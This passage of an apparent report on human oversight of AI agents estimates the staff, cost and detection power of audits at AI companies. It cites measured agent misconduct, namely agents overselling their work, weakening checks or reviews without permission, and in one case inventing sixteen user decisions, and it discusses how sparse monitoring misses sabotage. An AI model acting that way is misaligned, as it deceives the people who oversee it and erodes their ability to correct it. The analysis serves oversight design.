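This result is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The human reviews that disappeared may have been catching very little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults. A company that sees it could reasonably decide to spend fewer human hours on routine code.

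Developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is easier than repairing it. Suppose that 1,000 changes contain 20 faults, and developers notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 1%, and 10 faults remain. If output doubles to 2,000 changes with 60 faults, and developers notice and revert only a third, the revert rate is still 1% but 40 faults remain.

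He and colleagues similarly warn that reverts miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. The firm may also have used AI for safer changes. And the share of pull requests reverted can stay level while the number of reverts grows. They estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

The revert rate is even less useful for auditing agents' behaviour. If an agent copies a password to the wrong place or quietly weakens a test, the software may keep working, so nobody has a reason to undo the change.

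### Minutes for each unit

The table gives three review times for each unit.

| Unit | Estimate | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Low | 1 | Assumed: about 240 words of context |
| Action | Middle | 3 | Assumed: about 700 words of context |
| Action | High | 15 | Assumed: reading one code change |
| Transcript | Low | 4 | Measured: short web tasks |
| Transcript | Middle | 30 | Calculated: reading a 7,230-word log once |
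| Transcript | High | 465 | Calculated: reading one agent-hour of text at the Navier–Stokes rate |
| Research project | Low | 90 | Time limit that researchers set in an experiment |
| Research project | Middle | 960 | Assumed: two eight-hour days of expert grading |
| Research project | High | 3,000 | Reported: at least 50 hours of log analysis per run |

All the figures for actions are assumptions. One minute is enough to read a command, its result and the agent's stated reason for it. The high figure is for an action that submits new code. The typical AI-written pull request in the study by He and colleagues changed 66 lines, which would take about 13 minutes to check at an assumed five lines a minute.

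The middle figure for transcripts comes from the Magentic-One log described earlier and covers reading without outside checking. It also fits the estimate that Anthropic's average transcript covers three to six minutes of agent time, which would take 23 to 47 minutes to read if those agents wrote as fast as the ones in the Navier–Stokes run.

For research projects, Kirgis and colleagues say only that grading took "days", so the two days in the table are a guess at the smallest number that fits. The high figure comes from people who wanted to explain a failure, and some audits will need less time.

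The low figures for transcripts and projects are hard to defend. Reviewers who spent about four minutes on a web task missed nearly half of the wrong answers, and those who spent 90 minutes on a research project did barely better than guessing. The middle figures allow more time, but nobody has measured how much reviewers catch in that time. A company could measure both the minutes per check and the catch probability by mixing transcripts with known faults into its reviewers' ordinary work and timing the reviews.

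## Turning a rate into hours and staff

Anthropic's agents made about 1 billion decisions in August 2026. A 1% audit of those actions, at the low estimate of one minute per check, works out as follows:

- 1 billion actions × 1% = 10 million checks a month
- 10 million checks × 1 minute ÷ 60 = about 167,000 hours a month
- 167,000 hours ÷ 150 = about 1,100 full-time reviewers

Anthropic has just over 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia, so almost a third of them would have to read commands full time. At three minutes per check, the audit would take 3,300 people, or nearly the whole company. At five minutes, it would take 5,600.

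Pistillo and colleagues inferred a volume of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a one percent sample is 500,000 to 1 million. A full-time reviewer has about 35 hours a week to read. At ten minutes per transcript, reading the sample would take 2,400 to 4,800 reviewers. Reading the Magentic-One log once takes half an hour, and at that pace the sample would take 7,200 to 14,400 reviewers.

The table uses the low and middle times from the previous section and gives the number of full-time reviewers that Anthropic would need.

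| What reviewers check | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, 1 minute each | 110 | 1,100 | 3,300 | 5,600 |
| Actions, 3 minutes each | 330 | 3,300 | 10,000 | 16,700 |
| Transcripts, 4 minutes each | 100–190 | 960–1,900 | 2,900–5,800 | 4,800–9,600 |
| Transcripts, 30 minutes each | 720–1,400 | 7,200–14,400 | 21,700–43,300 | 36,100–72,200 |

These numbers are probably too low, because they are based on reviewers spending all of their 1,800 hours a year on checks. A reviewer who does five hours of careful checking in an eight-hour day, and spends the rest on breaks, training and discussing doubtful cases, does 1,125 hours of checking a year. The cheapest action audit would then need about 1,800 reviewers instead of 1,100.

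### The cost to each researcher at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures allow a different kind of estimate because they relate agent time to human time. At 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday, there are an average of 45.6 agent-hours to review per researcher each working day. One percent of that is about 27 minutes of agent activity.

If checking an hour of agent activity takes an hour, a 1% audit takes each researcher 27 minutes a day. If the agents write as much as those in the Navier–Stokes run and the reviewer reads all of it, the same audit requires about three and a half hours.

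| Time to check one agent-hour | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 min | 27 min | 1 h 22 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 7 h 45 min (reading everything) | 21 min | 3 h 32 min | 10 h 37 min | 17 h 41 min |

At 3%, reading everything takes longer than the working day.

The 27-minute figure depends on what OpenAI means by a day. Its September report compared agents with "every workday of human labor", and Pistillo and colleagues read the November figure the same way. However, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day. In that case, agents also work at the weekend, and someone has to check those hours on Monday. A researcher who works five days a week would have 64 agent-hours per working day, and the 1% audit would take 38 minutes.

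Some of this time may not be extra work, because researchers already look at some of what their agents do. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But researchers probably look when something seems to be going wrong, while a random spot check also covers sessions that seem fine. Researchers also have a reason to want their own agents' work to pass.

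An average hides large differences between researchers. By mid-October, more than two thirds of them sometimes ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If everyone had to check 1% of their own agents' work, the people with the most agents would have the most to check. A shared team of reviewers would avoid this and be more independent, but its members would know less about each project.

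Some staff could almost read everything their agents produce. Inc. Russia reports Anthropic's estimate that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read a day's output from their agents. Reading one percent of it would take less than two and a half minutes. If the estimate covers only what the agents deliver, such as summaries and draft emails, reading the full transcripts would take longer.

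### Why one percentage gives such different answers

Dividing the estimates for actions, transcripts and agent-hours by the amount of agent activity each covers puts them on the same scale. In August, Anthropic's agents averaged about 45 decisions per agent-hour, so checking all the actions in one agent-hour at a minute each would take 45 minutes. The same division works for transcripts, at 10 to 20 per agent-hour.

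| What reviewers check | Human time per agent-hour audited |
|---|---|
| Actions, 1 minute each | 45 min |
| Transcripts, 4 minutes each | 40–79 min |
| Actions, 3 minutes each | 2 h 14 min |
| Transcripts, 30 minutes each | 5–10 h |
| All text, at the Navier–Stokes rate | 7 h 45 min |

Quick checks take about the same amount of staff time whether reviewers check actions or transcripts. Thorough reading also takes about the same time whether it is done by the transcript or by the hour. Most of the difference in staffing therefore comes from how closely reviewers look, rather than from the unit they review.

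Finished projects are an exception. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 researchers who each complete ten projects a year with agents' help. A 1% audit covers 100 projects, and at two days each it takes 1,600 hours, less than one reviewer works in a year. At OpenAI's ratio, the average project would include about 1,150 agent-hours, so two days of grading allows 50 seconds per agent-hour. The audit takes so little time because the reviewer reads the result and skips nearly all of the record.

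The number of reviewers therefore depends most on the assumed minutes per check. The previous section's low and high estimates for checking an action are one minute and 15 minutes, so checking the same 1% would take between 1,100 and 16,700 reviewers. The count of actions is much more certain.

The number of transcripts is very uncertain, but this has a limited effect on the staff needed, because fewer transcripts would mean longer ones and the total amount of text would stay the same. If transcripts averaged an hour of agent time, a 1% sample would shrink to about 50,000 a week. Reading them in full at the Navier–Stokes rate would take about 11,200 reviewers, which is within the range for half-hour checks of the shorter transcripts.

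If reviewers were limited to half an hour on each of those 50,000 long transcripts, 720 people could do the job, but they would read only about a fifteenth of each one. A company could accurately report a 1% audit in either case.

### Who could do the checking

AI safety researchers have the most relevant training, but there are few of them. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI at about 100 in 2018 and about 600 by 2025. If all 600 became full-time reviewers, they would supply about 1.1 million hours a year, but checking 1% of Anthropic's actions at a minute each takes 2 million hours.

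The field has probably grown since then. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through hiring and partly because researchers moved from other work. If the whole field had grown that much, it would have about 1,060 people and 1.9 million hours, still slightly fewer hours than one company's least time-consuming action audit would take.

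This comparison is useful for scale, but it would be strange to staff an audit only with safety researchers. Few of them were trained to read agent logs, and many security analysts and software engineers could do it well. Ordinary technical knowledge is enough to recognise that an agent has copied a password to a public page, but deciding whether a small change to a training script would weaken a safety test may take someone who has worked on that kind of test.

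The obvious arrangement is for trained generalists to do the first check and refer doubtful cases to specialists. The savings depend on how many cases they refer. Suppose generalists check 10 million actions a month, spending one minute on each, and specialists spend half an hour on each referral.

| Share of checks referred | Specialist hours a month | Full-time specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25,000 | 170 |
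| 1.8% | 90,000 | 600 |
| 3.3% | 167,000 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 250,000 | 1,700 |

If generalists refer one case in 30 (3.3%), the specialists' work takes as long as the generalists'. The 600 researchers counted in 2025 could handle a referral rate of 1.8%. Generalists who knew this might hesitate to refer cases that merely looked odd to them, which may include some of the worst problems.

Recent hiring has made the long-run supply of reviewers harder to judge. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of the company's new technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026. People who would once have taken those jobs could become reviewers, but junior technical work also teaches people to spot mistakes in it. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and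 code needed to find errors. A company that hires reviewers straight out of university may have to have them do some of that work by hand, which would take up some of their 1,800 hours.

### What it would cost

The figures below assume that a reviewer costs an employer $50 to $200 an hour including overheads, or $90,000 to $360,000 a year. The low end is for a trained generalist and the high end is for a specialist. Specialists at the leading AI companies may well cost more.

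| 1% audit at Anthropic | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, 1 minute each | 2 million | $100–400 million |
| Actions, 3 minutes each | 6 million | $300 million–1.2 billion |
| Transcripts, 30 minutes each | 13–26 million | $650 million–5.2 billion |

These are large sums, but the agents are expensive too. OpenAI's spending figures give a rough idea of how the two compare. In October the heaviest-using 10% of its researchers each used at least $23,000 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the next 40% used at least the median of $2,400. Even if everyone below the median used nothing, the average would be:

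**0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400 = $3,260 a day**

That is about $71 per agent-hour over 45.6 agent-hours, and the true average is higher. If one agent-hour takes an hour to check, auditing 1% of agent-hours with a reviewer at $200 an hour adds $2 per agent-hour, or about 3%. Reading everything at the Navier–Stokes rate would add about $15.50 per agent-hour, or 22%.

Customer prices include a profit margin, so the audit would be a larger share of OpenAI's own costs. Even so, the lighter audit looks affordable for a company that can pay for the agents. Finding enough people to do it would be harder than paying for it. Chan and colleagues note that an organisation with the capacity for oversight may still not use it, because of cost or negligence.

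### If agents' work keeps growing

Each of these estimates covers a single month or day, and agent work has been growing fast. Infobae reports that OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 was 11 times its level in May, which was therefore about 0.5. If the 5.7 figure is from mid-October, agent runtime per human workday doubled about every six weeks over the whole period. Growth slowed from doubling about every five weeks before mid-August to about every ten weeks afterward.

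Anthropic's figures suggest a similar pace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the company as saying that its agents' combined hours passed human working hours for the first time in March. By August, interactive agents alone were working six times as many hours as people. If the combined total was only just above human hours in March, agent hours per human hour grew at least sixfold in five months, doubling at least every eight or nine weeks.

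A 1% audit would take each OpenAI researcher 27 minutes a day if checking one agent-hour takes one hour. The next table shows how that time would grow with steady doubling. The six-week and ten-week doubling times come from OpenAI's measurements. The fifteen-week doubling time applies if the 5.7 figure dates from mid-November.

| Agent work doubles every | Growth in a year | Daily checking after 6 months | Daily checking after a year |
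|---|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 11-fold | 1.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 weeks | 37-fold | 2.8 hours | 17 hours |
| 6 weeks | 400-fold | 9 hours | 185 hours |

If agent activity doubles every ten weeks, checking 1% of it would fill an eight-hour day after about 41 weeks. Anthropic's action audit with the fewest reviewers would go from needing 1,100 to about 41,000 in a year. If the company kept 1,100, they would be checking 0.03% of actions by then.

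This calculation shouldn't be read as a forecast, since extending spending in the same way quickly produces absurd figures. OpenAI's median daily spending per researcher rose by 62% between September and October, and twelve more months at that rate would bring it to about $780,000. TechRadar reports that the 90th percentile rose even faster, from $11,000 to $23,000 in one month. Computing power would run short long before every researcher could use agents on that scale, and the number of experiments worth running is limited.

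A few more doublings are plausible, though, and human effort has been growing much more slowly. At the January-to-September rate, OpenAI's documented safety and alignment work doubles about every ten months. That work also includes research, so the hours available for reviewing agents may have grown faster or slower than the total.

Better tools could reduce the time per check. But if the number of checks doubled every ten weeks for a year, a three-minute check would have to shrink to about five seconds to keep the total checking time constant. The redesigned interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested saved twelve seconds out of almost four minutes.

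### What a fixed team can check

In practice, an organisation is more likely to know how many reviewers it can hire than what percentage it needs. Turning the formula around gives the rate that a team can sustain:

**audit rate = reviewers × 150 × 60 ÷ (items per month × minutes per check)**

Ten reviewers have 90,000 minutes a month between them. At one minute per action, they can check 90,000 of Anthropic's billion actions, or 0.009%. The last two rows of the table below apply the formula to the earlier example of 1,000 research staff at OpenAI's ratio. Their agents run for about 960,000 hours a month.

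| What reviewers check | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | 1,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's actions, 1 minute each | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's actions, 3 minutes each | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's transcripts, 4 minutes each | 0.005–0.01% | 0.05–0.1% | 0.5–1% |
| Anthropic's transcripts, 30 minutes each | 0.0007–0.0014% | 0.007–0.014% | 0.07–0.14% |
| Agent-hours of 1,000 staff, 1 hour each | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16% |
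| Agent-hours of 1,000 staff, reading everything | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

No team of 1,000 or fewer could comfortably reach a 1% spot-check rate at Anthropic's volume. The smaller organisation could reach 1% with about 64 reviewers if an hour of checking per agent-hour is enough. If reviewers have to read everything, it would need about 500, or one reviewer for every two researchers.

Ten reviewers would do a substantial amount of work, even though they would cover only a tiny percentage of the total. At one minute per action, each reviewer would judge 9,000 actions a month, or about 430 per working day. If they instead spent half an hour reading each transcript, the ten of them would get through about 690 a week, compared with the roughly 50 that people at Anthropic now review. Any large AI company could afford a team of ten, or even 100.

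### Agents that wait for people

Everything so far applies to checks made after the agent has acted. If the agent has to stop until a person approves the next step, the check also delays the work.

Suppose an agent takes an action every 16 seconds while it is working, the faster of the two rates estimated from Anthropic's figures. One hundred actions take about 27 minutes. At a 1% audit rate, the agent stops for review once in that time on average. If the reviewer answers within a minute, the work takes about 28 minutes. If the reviewer takes half an hour, the work takes about 57 minutes, and the agent spends more than half of that waiting. If the agent sends the request in the evening and the reviewer answers 15 hours later, 27 minutes of work isn't finished until the next day.

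If agents wait half an hour for each of 10 million checks a month, they wait 5 million hours in total. At a minute per check, reviewers would need 167,000 hours to do the work. Automated monitors avoid most of this delay. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's main internal platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds.

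Shorter waits require reviewers with time to spare. For a single reviewer who receives requests at random moments, and whose checks vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from request to answer:

**average time = average length of a check ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)**

If each check takes three minutes, a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time takes 30 minutes to answer on average, and one who is busy half the time takes six. Cutting the average response time from 30 minutes to six therefore takes 1.8 times as many reviewers for the same number of checks, if each reviewer has a separate queue. A shared queue works better because requests can go to whoever is free, but only if any reviewer can judge any request.

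Anthropic reported that agents were idle 80% of the time, waiting for people. At that rate, an agent in a 100-minute session works for only 20 minutes. Doubling its speed would shorten the session by 10 minutes, while removing the waits would shorten it by 80. Pistillo and colleagues cite the 80% figure as an example of how human steps become bottlenecks once agents do the rest, which gives companies a growing incentive to remove those steps.

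The 80 minutes should not all be counted as oversight time. Agents wait for instructions, decisions and feedback as well as approvals, according to Business Today, and the person they are waiting for may be in a meeting or working with another agent. TechRadar reports that the figure covers only interactive sessions, so it doesn't apply to agents that run in the background.

Waiting costs the company less than one might assume from the 80% figure, because an agent that has stopped writes no text and leaves most of its computing power free for others. An employee can keep the computers busy by starting four more sessions while the first one waits, but then has five agents to supervise. According to Business Today, the share of interactive sessions that Anthropic staff used for setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

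## Judging what a small rate can detect

A team that checks 0.01% of agents' work can learn a lot about how often agents misbehave and still miss nearly every bad act. Estimating that rate takes a few thousand randomly chosen transcripts, however many the agents produce. Catching a particular act requires somebody to check that act, so the chance of catching it depends on the percentage of work checked. An organisation that wants to do both has to budget for them separately.

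### Estimating how common bad behaviour is

Suppose that a fraction p of all transcripts is bad, and that reviewers draw n transcripts at random and recognise every bad one. Each transcript they draw has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still believable after a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

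**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

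If 3,000 random transcripts are all clean, the true rate of bad transcripts is below about 0.1%. This holds whether the 3,000 came from one million transcripts or 100 million, because each draw is equally likely to hit a bad one. The total matters only when reviewers check most of the transcripts. If they check 990 of 1,000 and find no bad ones, they can be fairly sure that there are none, because a single bad transcript would have had only a 1% chance of being missed.

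Reviewing 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or a month's work for three or four full-time reviewers. A 1% audit of 75 million transcripts a week, the middle of the range inferred for Anthropic, would take 125,000 hours every week. The larger audit would give a tighter limit on the rate of bad behaviour, but a company doesn't need it to find out whether that rate is below one in a thousand.

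| Limit on the bad rate | Clean transcripts needed | Hours at 10 minutes each | Bad transcripts possible among 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 10 | 3.75 million |
| 1% | 300 | 50 | 750,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 | 75,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.0004% | 750,000 | 125,000 | 300 |

A rate below 0.1% could still mean 75,000 bad transcripts a week. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that ruling out very low rates takes an extremely large sample. This limit is acceptable for their purpose because they were looking for flaws in standard tests of AI models, where a few bad transcripts hardly change the score. A company whose agents can change its security settings may care about even one bad transcript.

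Reviewers who miss some bad transcripts need a larger sample. If they recognise a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). To show that fewer than 5% of transcripts are bad, Mohl and colleagues calculate that reviewers need 59 clean transcripts if they miss nothing, about 75 if they recognise 80% of bad ones and 119 if they recognise half. At the 54% catch probability from the browser studies, 3,000 clean transcripts would limit the rate to 0.19% instead of 0.1%, and reaching 0.1% would take about 5,500. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

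Quick checks can therefore be more useful per hour than slow ones. In an hour, a reviewer can do 15 four-minute checks with a 54% detection rate, which are worth about eight perfect checks. Two half-hour checks with an assumed 90% detection rate are worth fewer than two. For the same hours, quick checks give a much tighter limit, but only on behaviour that a reviewer can see in four minutes. If a kind of sabotage takes half an hour to notice, quick checks will miss it no matter how many the reviewer does.

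Very small samples reveal little about how often an agent does damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of an agent on office tasks such as updating contracts and closing support cases. After eight runs without damage, the true damage rate could still have been as high as 36.9%, and after 16 it could have been as high as 20.6%. On one task the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs, although all 32 counted as passes. If the true damage rate on that task was one in eight, someone who stopped after eight runs would have had a 34% chance of seeing no damage.

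Once reviewers do find bad transcripts, they can estimate the rate directly. The usual 95% margin of error is:

**1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

With 200 transcripts and a true rate of 2%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the sample can barely distinguish 2% from zero. With 3,000 transcripts, the margin is half a point.

### A measured rate for coding agents

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a realistic rate for these formulas. The study, from the AI research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. An AI judge checked each transcript for "overselling", which means giving the user a false or overconfident picture of the work, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening a check or review without permission.

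The judge marked a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as destruction that is hard to reverse. In one severe case that Transluce describes, an agent was supposed to ask a user sixteen questions about a project, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen decisions and saved them as the user's own.

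| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

If 2% of sessions include a severe case of a given behaviour, a random sample of 100 sessions has an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^100). Reading all 100 sessions at half an hour each would take 50 hours. If reviewers recognise only 54% of severe cases, their chance of finding at least one drops to 66%. An organisation with agents like those in SWE-chat could still find out within a week or two that it has a problem.

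At the 0.1% rate in Transluce's own sessions, a sample of 100 transcripts would include a severe case of overselling less than 10% of the time. If the 0.0% for monitor evasion means no cases at all, the rule of three puts the true rate in those sessions below about 0.08%, assuming the judge missed nothing. Rates differ so much between the two groups of sessions that a company can't simply use someone else's. Part of the difference may be due to opportunity, since an agent can evade a review only if the session includes one.

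One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, almost half. This user's sessions had detailed rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. The 1.9% rate is correct for the sessions in the dataset, but another group of users could have a very different rate.

The judge is another source of error. An AI model drafted the judge's detailed instructions from a short description and examples, and people revised them after reading samples of the judge's decisions. A second AI model challenged each severe verdict. These steps were mainly meant to remove false alarms. Transluce found it harder to detect agents that misled people by leaving something out, so the true rates could be higher. Another limitation is that most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

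If Anthropic's 75 million transcripts a week average only two to five decisions, each one gives the agent much less opportunity to misbehave than a long coding session does. Multiplying 75 million by 2% to get 1.5 million severe cases a week would therefore be a mistake.

### Catching a particular act

Suppose that an agent does one bad thing. At an audit rate r, there is a probability r that a reviewer checks it, and then a probability d that the reviewer recognises it. The chance of catching it is r × d, so it escapes with probability 1 − r × d. If there are k bad items and each escapes or doesn't independently of the others, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − r × d)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

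**1 − (1 − r × d)^k**

| Audit rate | Catch probability | 1 bad item | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Bad items for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 59,900 |

With a random 1% audit and perfect reviewers, a single bad act has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. Agents would have to commit 299 bad acts before reviewers had a 95% chance of catching at least one. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad acts they see, the number rises to 598. With those same reviewers and a 0.01% audit, it is about 60,000. People at the leading companies review an even smaller share than 0.01%, but those companies use monitors to select most of the items for review rather than sampling at random.

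An audit that catches one bad item can still miss most of the others. Out of 1,000 bad items, a 1% audit with a 50% chance of catching each bad item reviewed finds five on average and misses 995. The five are still valuable, because the company can use them to work out what to search for in the rest of its logs.

The percentage checked matters a lot here, although it made no difference to the rule of three. The two formulas agree if the number of bad transcripts grows in proportion to the total. A sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including a bad transcript if there are 1,000 among a million, and the same chance if there are 100,000 among 100 million. But if there is only one bad transcript, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it among a million and a 0.003% chance among 100 million. Carelessness probably grows with the amount of work, so a fixed number of checks will keep revealing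 it. But if an agent sabotages one important experiment, the same number of checks becomes less likely to catch it as other agents produce more transcripts.

The formula assumes that each bad item gives reviewers an independent chance of finding a problem, but clustering can break this assumption. If 300 bad actions are spread over 300 transcripts, a 1% audit of transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one. If all 300 are in the same transcript, the chance is 1%. A 1% audit of individual actions would still include at least one of them 95% of the time, though the reviewer might not recognise it as bad without the rest of the session.

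Reviewers' mistakes can cluster too. A catch probability of 50% could mean that reviewers notice any given bad item half the time, in which case 598 items are enough. It could also mean that they always notice half of the kinds of misconduct and never the other half. If all 598 items are of one kind, the chance of catching any of them is about 50%, and more items of that kind or a higher audit rate won't raise it. Testing reviewers with several kinds of planted fault would show which is closer to the truth.

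Catching a bad act afterwards may also be too late. If an agent keeps repeating the same act, the first one reviewers catch will be, on average, number 1 ÷ (r × d), where r is the audit rate and d is the catch probability. At a 1% audit rate and a 50% catch probability, that is the 200th. An agent that does it ten times a day would continue for about 20 days, plus however long the transcript waits in the reviewers' queue. That delay may be tolerable for misleading progress reports, which people can correct later, but not if the first act deleted the only copy of a dataset.

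Checking the same 1% before the agents act would stop at most one harmful action in a hundred. It makes more sense to count actions that could do irreversible damage separately and check all of them, as in the earlier example of 1,000 changes to a monitor's settings. The chance of stopping a bad change then equals the catch probability. At 54%, nearly half of the bad changes would still get through. A second reviewer who makes different mistakes would raise the chance of stopping one to 79%.

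### Auditing people's understanding

A few audits can be enough when the failure is widespread. Bodkin and colleagues designed their comprehension audits for the case where an AI company's researchers gradually stop understanding the work their agents produce. In the audit meeting, the people responsible for a piece of work explain how they designed it, what it does and how they reached their conclusions. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to come up with answers.

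Besides important or new work, auditors may choose work that automated measures suggest people barely reviewed, or work from a part of the company that hasn't been audited recently. They can draw their random choices from the whole company or from each unit. If preliminary reading suggests that the people involved understand the work, the auditors can skip the meeting and write a short "screening report". They can't do this with work chosen to give the minimum statistical coverage. This rule is sensible because an auditor who could drop the dull cases would no longer have a random sample.

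The contributors find out shortly before the meeting, so they have little time to study. If they fail, the company has to pause releases that depend on the work until the contributors can show they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
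|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers follow from 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the share that would fail and n is the number of audits. They assume that auditors recognise every failure and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If auditors recognised only half of the failures, the 17 audits would have a 90% chance of finding one instead of 99%. Taking all 17 from two or three teams would be worse, because people on the same team probably share the same gaps.

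Seventeen audits per quarter is a modest budget. A company where 25% of the work would fail is already in serious trouble, so audits need to detect lower failure rates too. At a 5% failure rate, 17 audits would find at least one failure only 58% of the time. If all 17 passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Ninety clean audits would lower that limit to about 3%. Bodkin and colleagues recognise this and recommend relying more on signs of risk when failures are rare.

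The time audits take isn't a strong reason to stop at 17. If each audit takes two days of preparation and a ninety-minute meeting, one auditor would spend about 300 hours on 17 audits. Ninety audits would take about 1,600 hours, the full working time of three or four people for a quarter. If two auditors attend each meeting, the hours roughly double. No company has yet tried the method.

Comprehension audits don't replace checks on the agents, because a team could explain its experiment very well without knowing that one of its agents had copied a password during it.

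### Correcting automated scores with human checks

An AI judge can score every transcript but makes mistakes, while people can check only a few. A random human sample can measure the judge's mistakes, and the organisation can then subtract them from the overall score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for a method known as prediction-powered inference:

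**corrected rate = judge's rate for everything − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)**

Suppose a judge marks 35% of a million sessions as overselling. People check a random 1,000 of them and find overselling in 340, while the judge had marked 370. The judge's rate in the sample is three percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for all the sessions is 32%. The human sample alone would give 34%, but the judge had marked 37% of the sample compared with 35% of all sessions, and the correction allows for that difference.

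The correction also makes the estimate more precise. If people and the judge disagree on 50 of the 1,000 sessions, the margin of error falls from 2.9 points for the human sample alone to 1.4 points. Without the judge, people would have to check about 4,600 sessions to get the same margin.

The advantage can disappear when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of sessions are bad, and the judge catches 80% of them but also wrongly marks 2% of good sessions. Because almost all sessions are good, most of the sessions it marks are false alarms. Simply subtracting the judge's errors then gives a margin of error about 9% wider than ignoring the judge would.

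Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a more flexible method that takes account of how well AI ratings predict human ones. The measure of this is R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. If R² is 0.7, 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings are as informative as 200 human reviews. More AI ratings help less and less, and the number of human reviews can never fall below:

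**reviews needed without AI × (1 − R²)**

In this example the minimum is 60. If the AI ratings don't predict human ones at all, they can't replace any human reviews. For the rare behaviour above, R² is about 0.35, so the judge could replace at most about a third of the human reviews. An organisation also has to run a pilot study to find its R², and if the pilot overestimates it, the organisation would have too few reviewers.

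Some groups of items are often worth checking more heavily than others. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling rare but important categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis, at a higher rate. Kim suggests more human reviews for the kinds of item where the AI predicts people poorly. Compared with spreading reviews evenly, this saved up to 12.9% when the AI was much better on one kind of item than on the other, but barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

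Each result then needs a weight equal to one divided by the item's chance of selection. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts. People check 100 flagged ones and find 40 bad, then check 100 unflagged ones and find one bad. The 40 represent 400 bad transcripts and the one represents 990, for a total of 1,390, or 1.4% of all transcripts. Without the weights, the estimate would be 41 out of 200, or 20.5%. Most of the 1.4% estimate depends on a single transcript, so the company should check many more unflagged ones before relying on it.

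Small weighted samples can at least show that an AI judge is badly wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked ten runs for each of three judges without seeing the judges' verdicts. The paper presents this check as a way to detect large errors and says that ten runs can't give a tight limit on the error rate.

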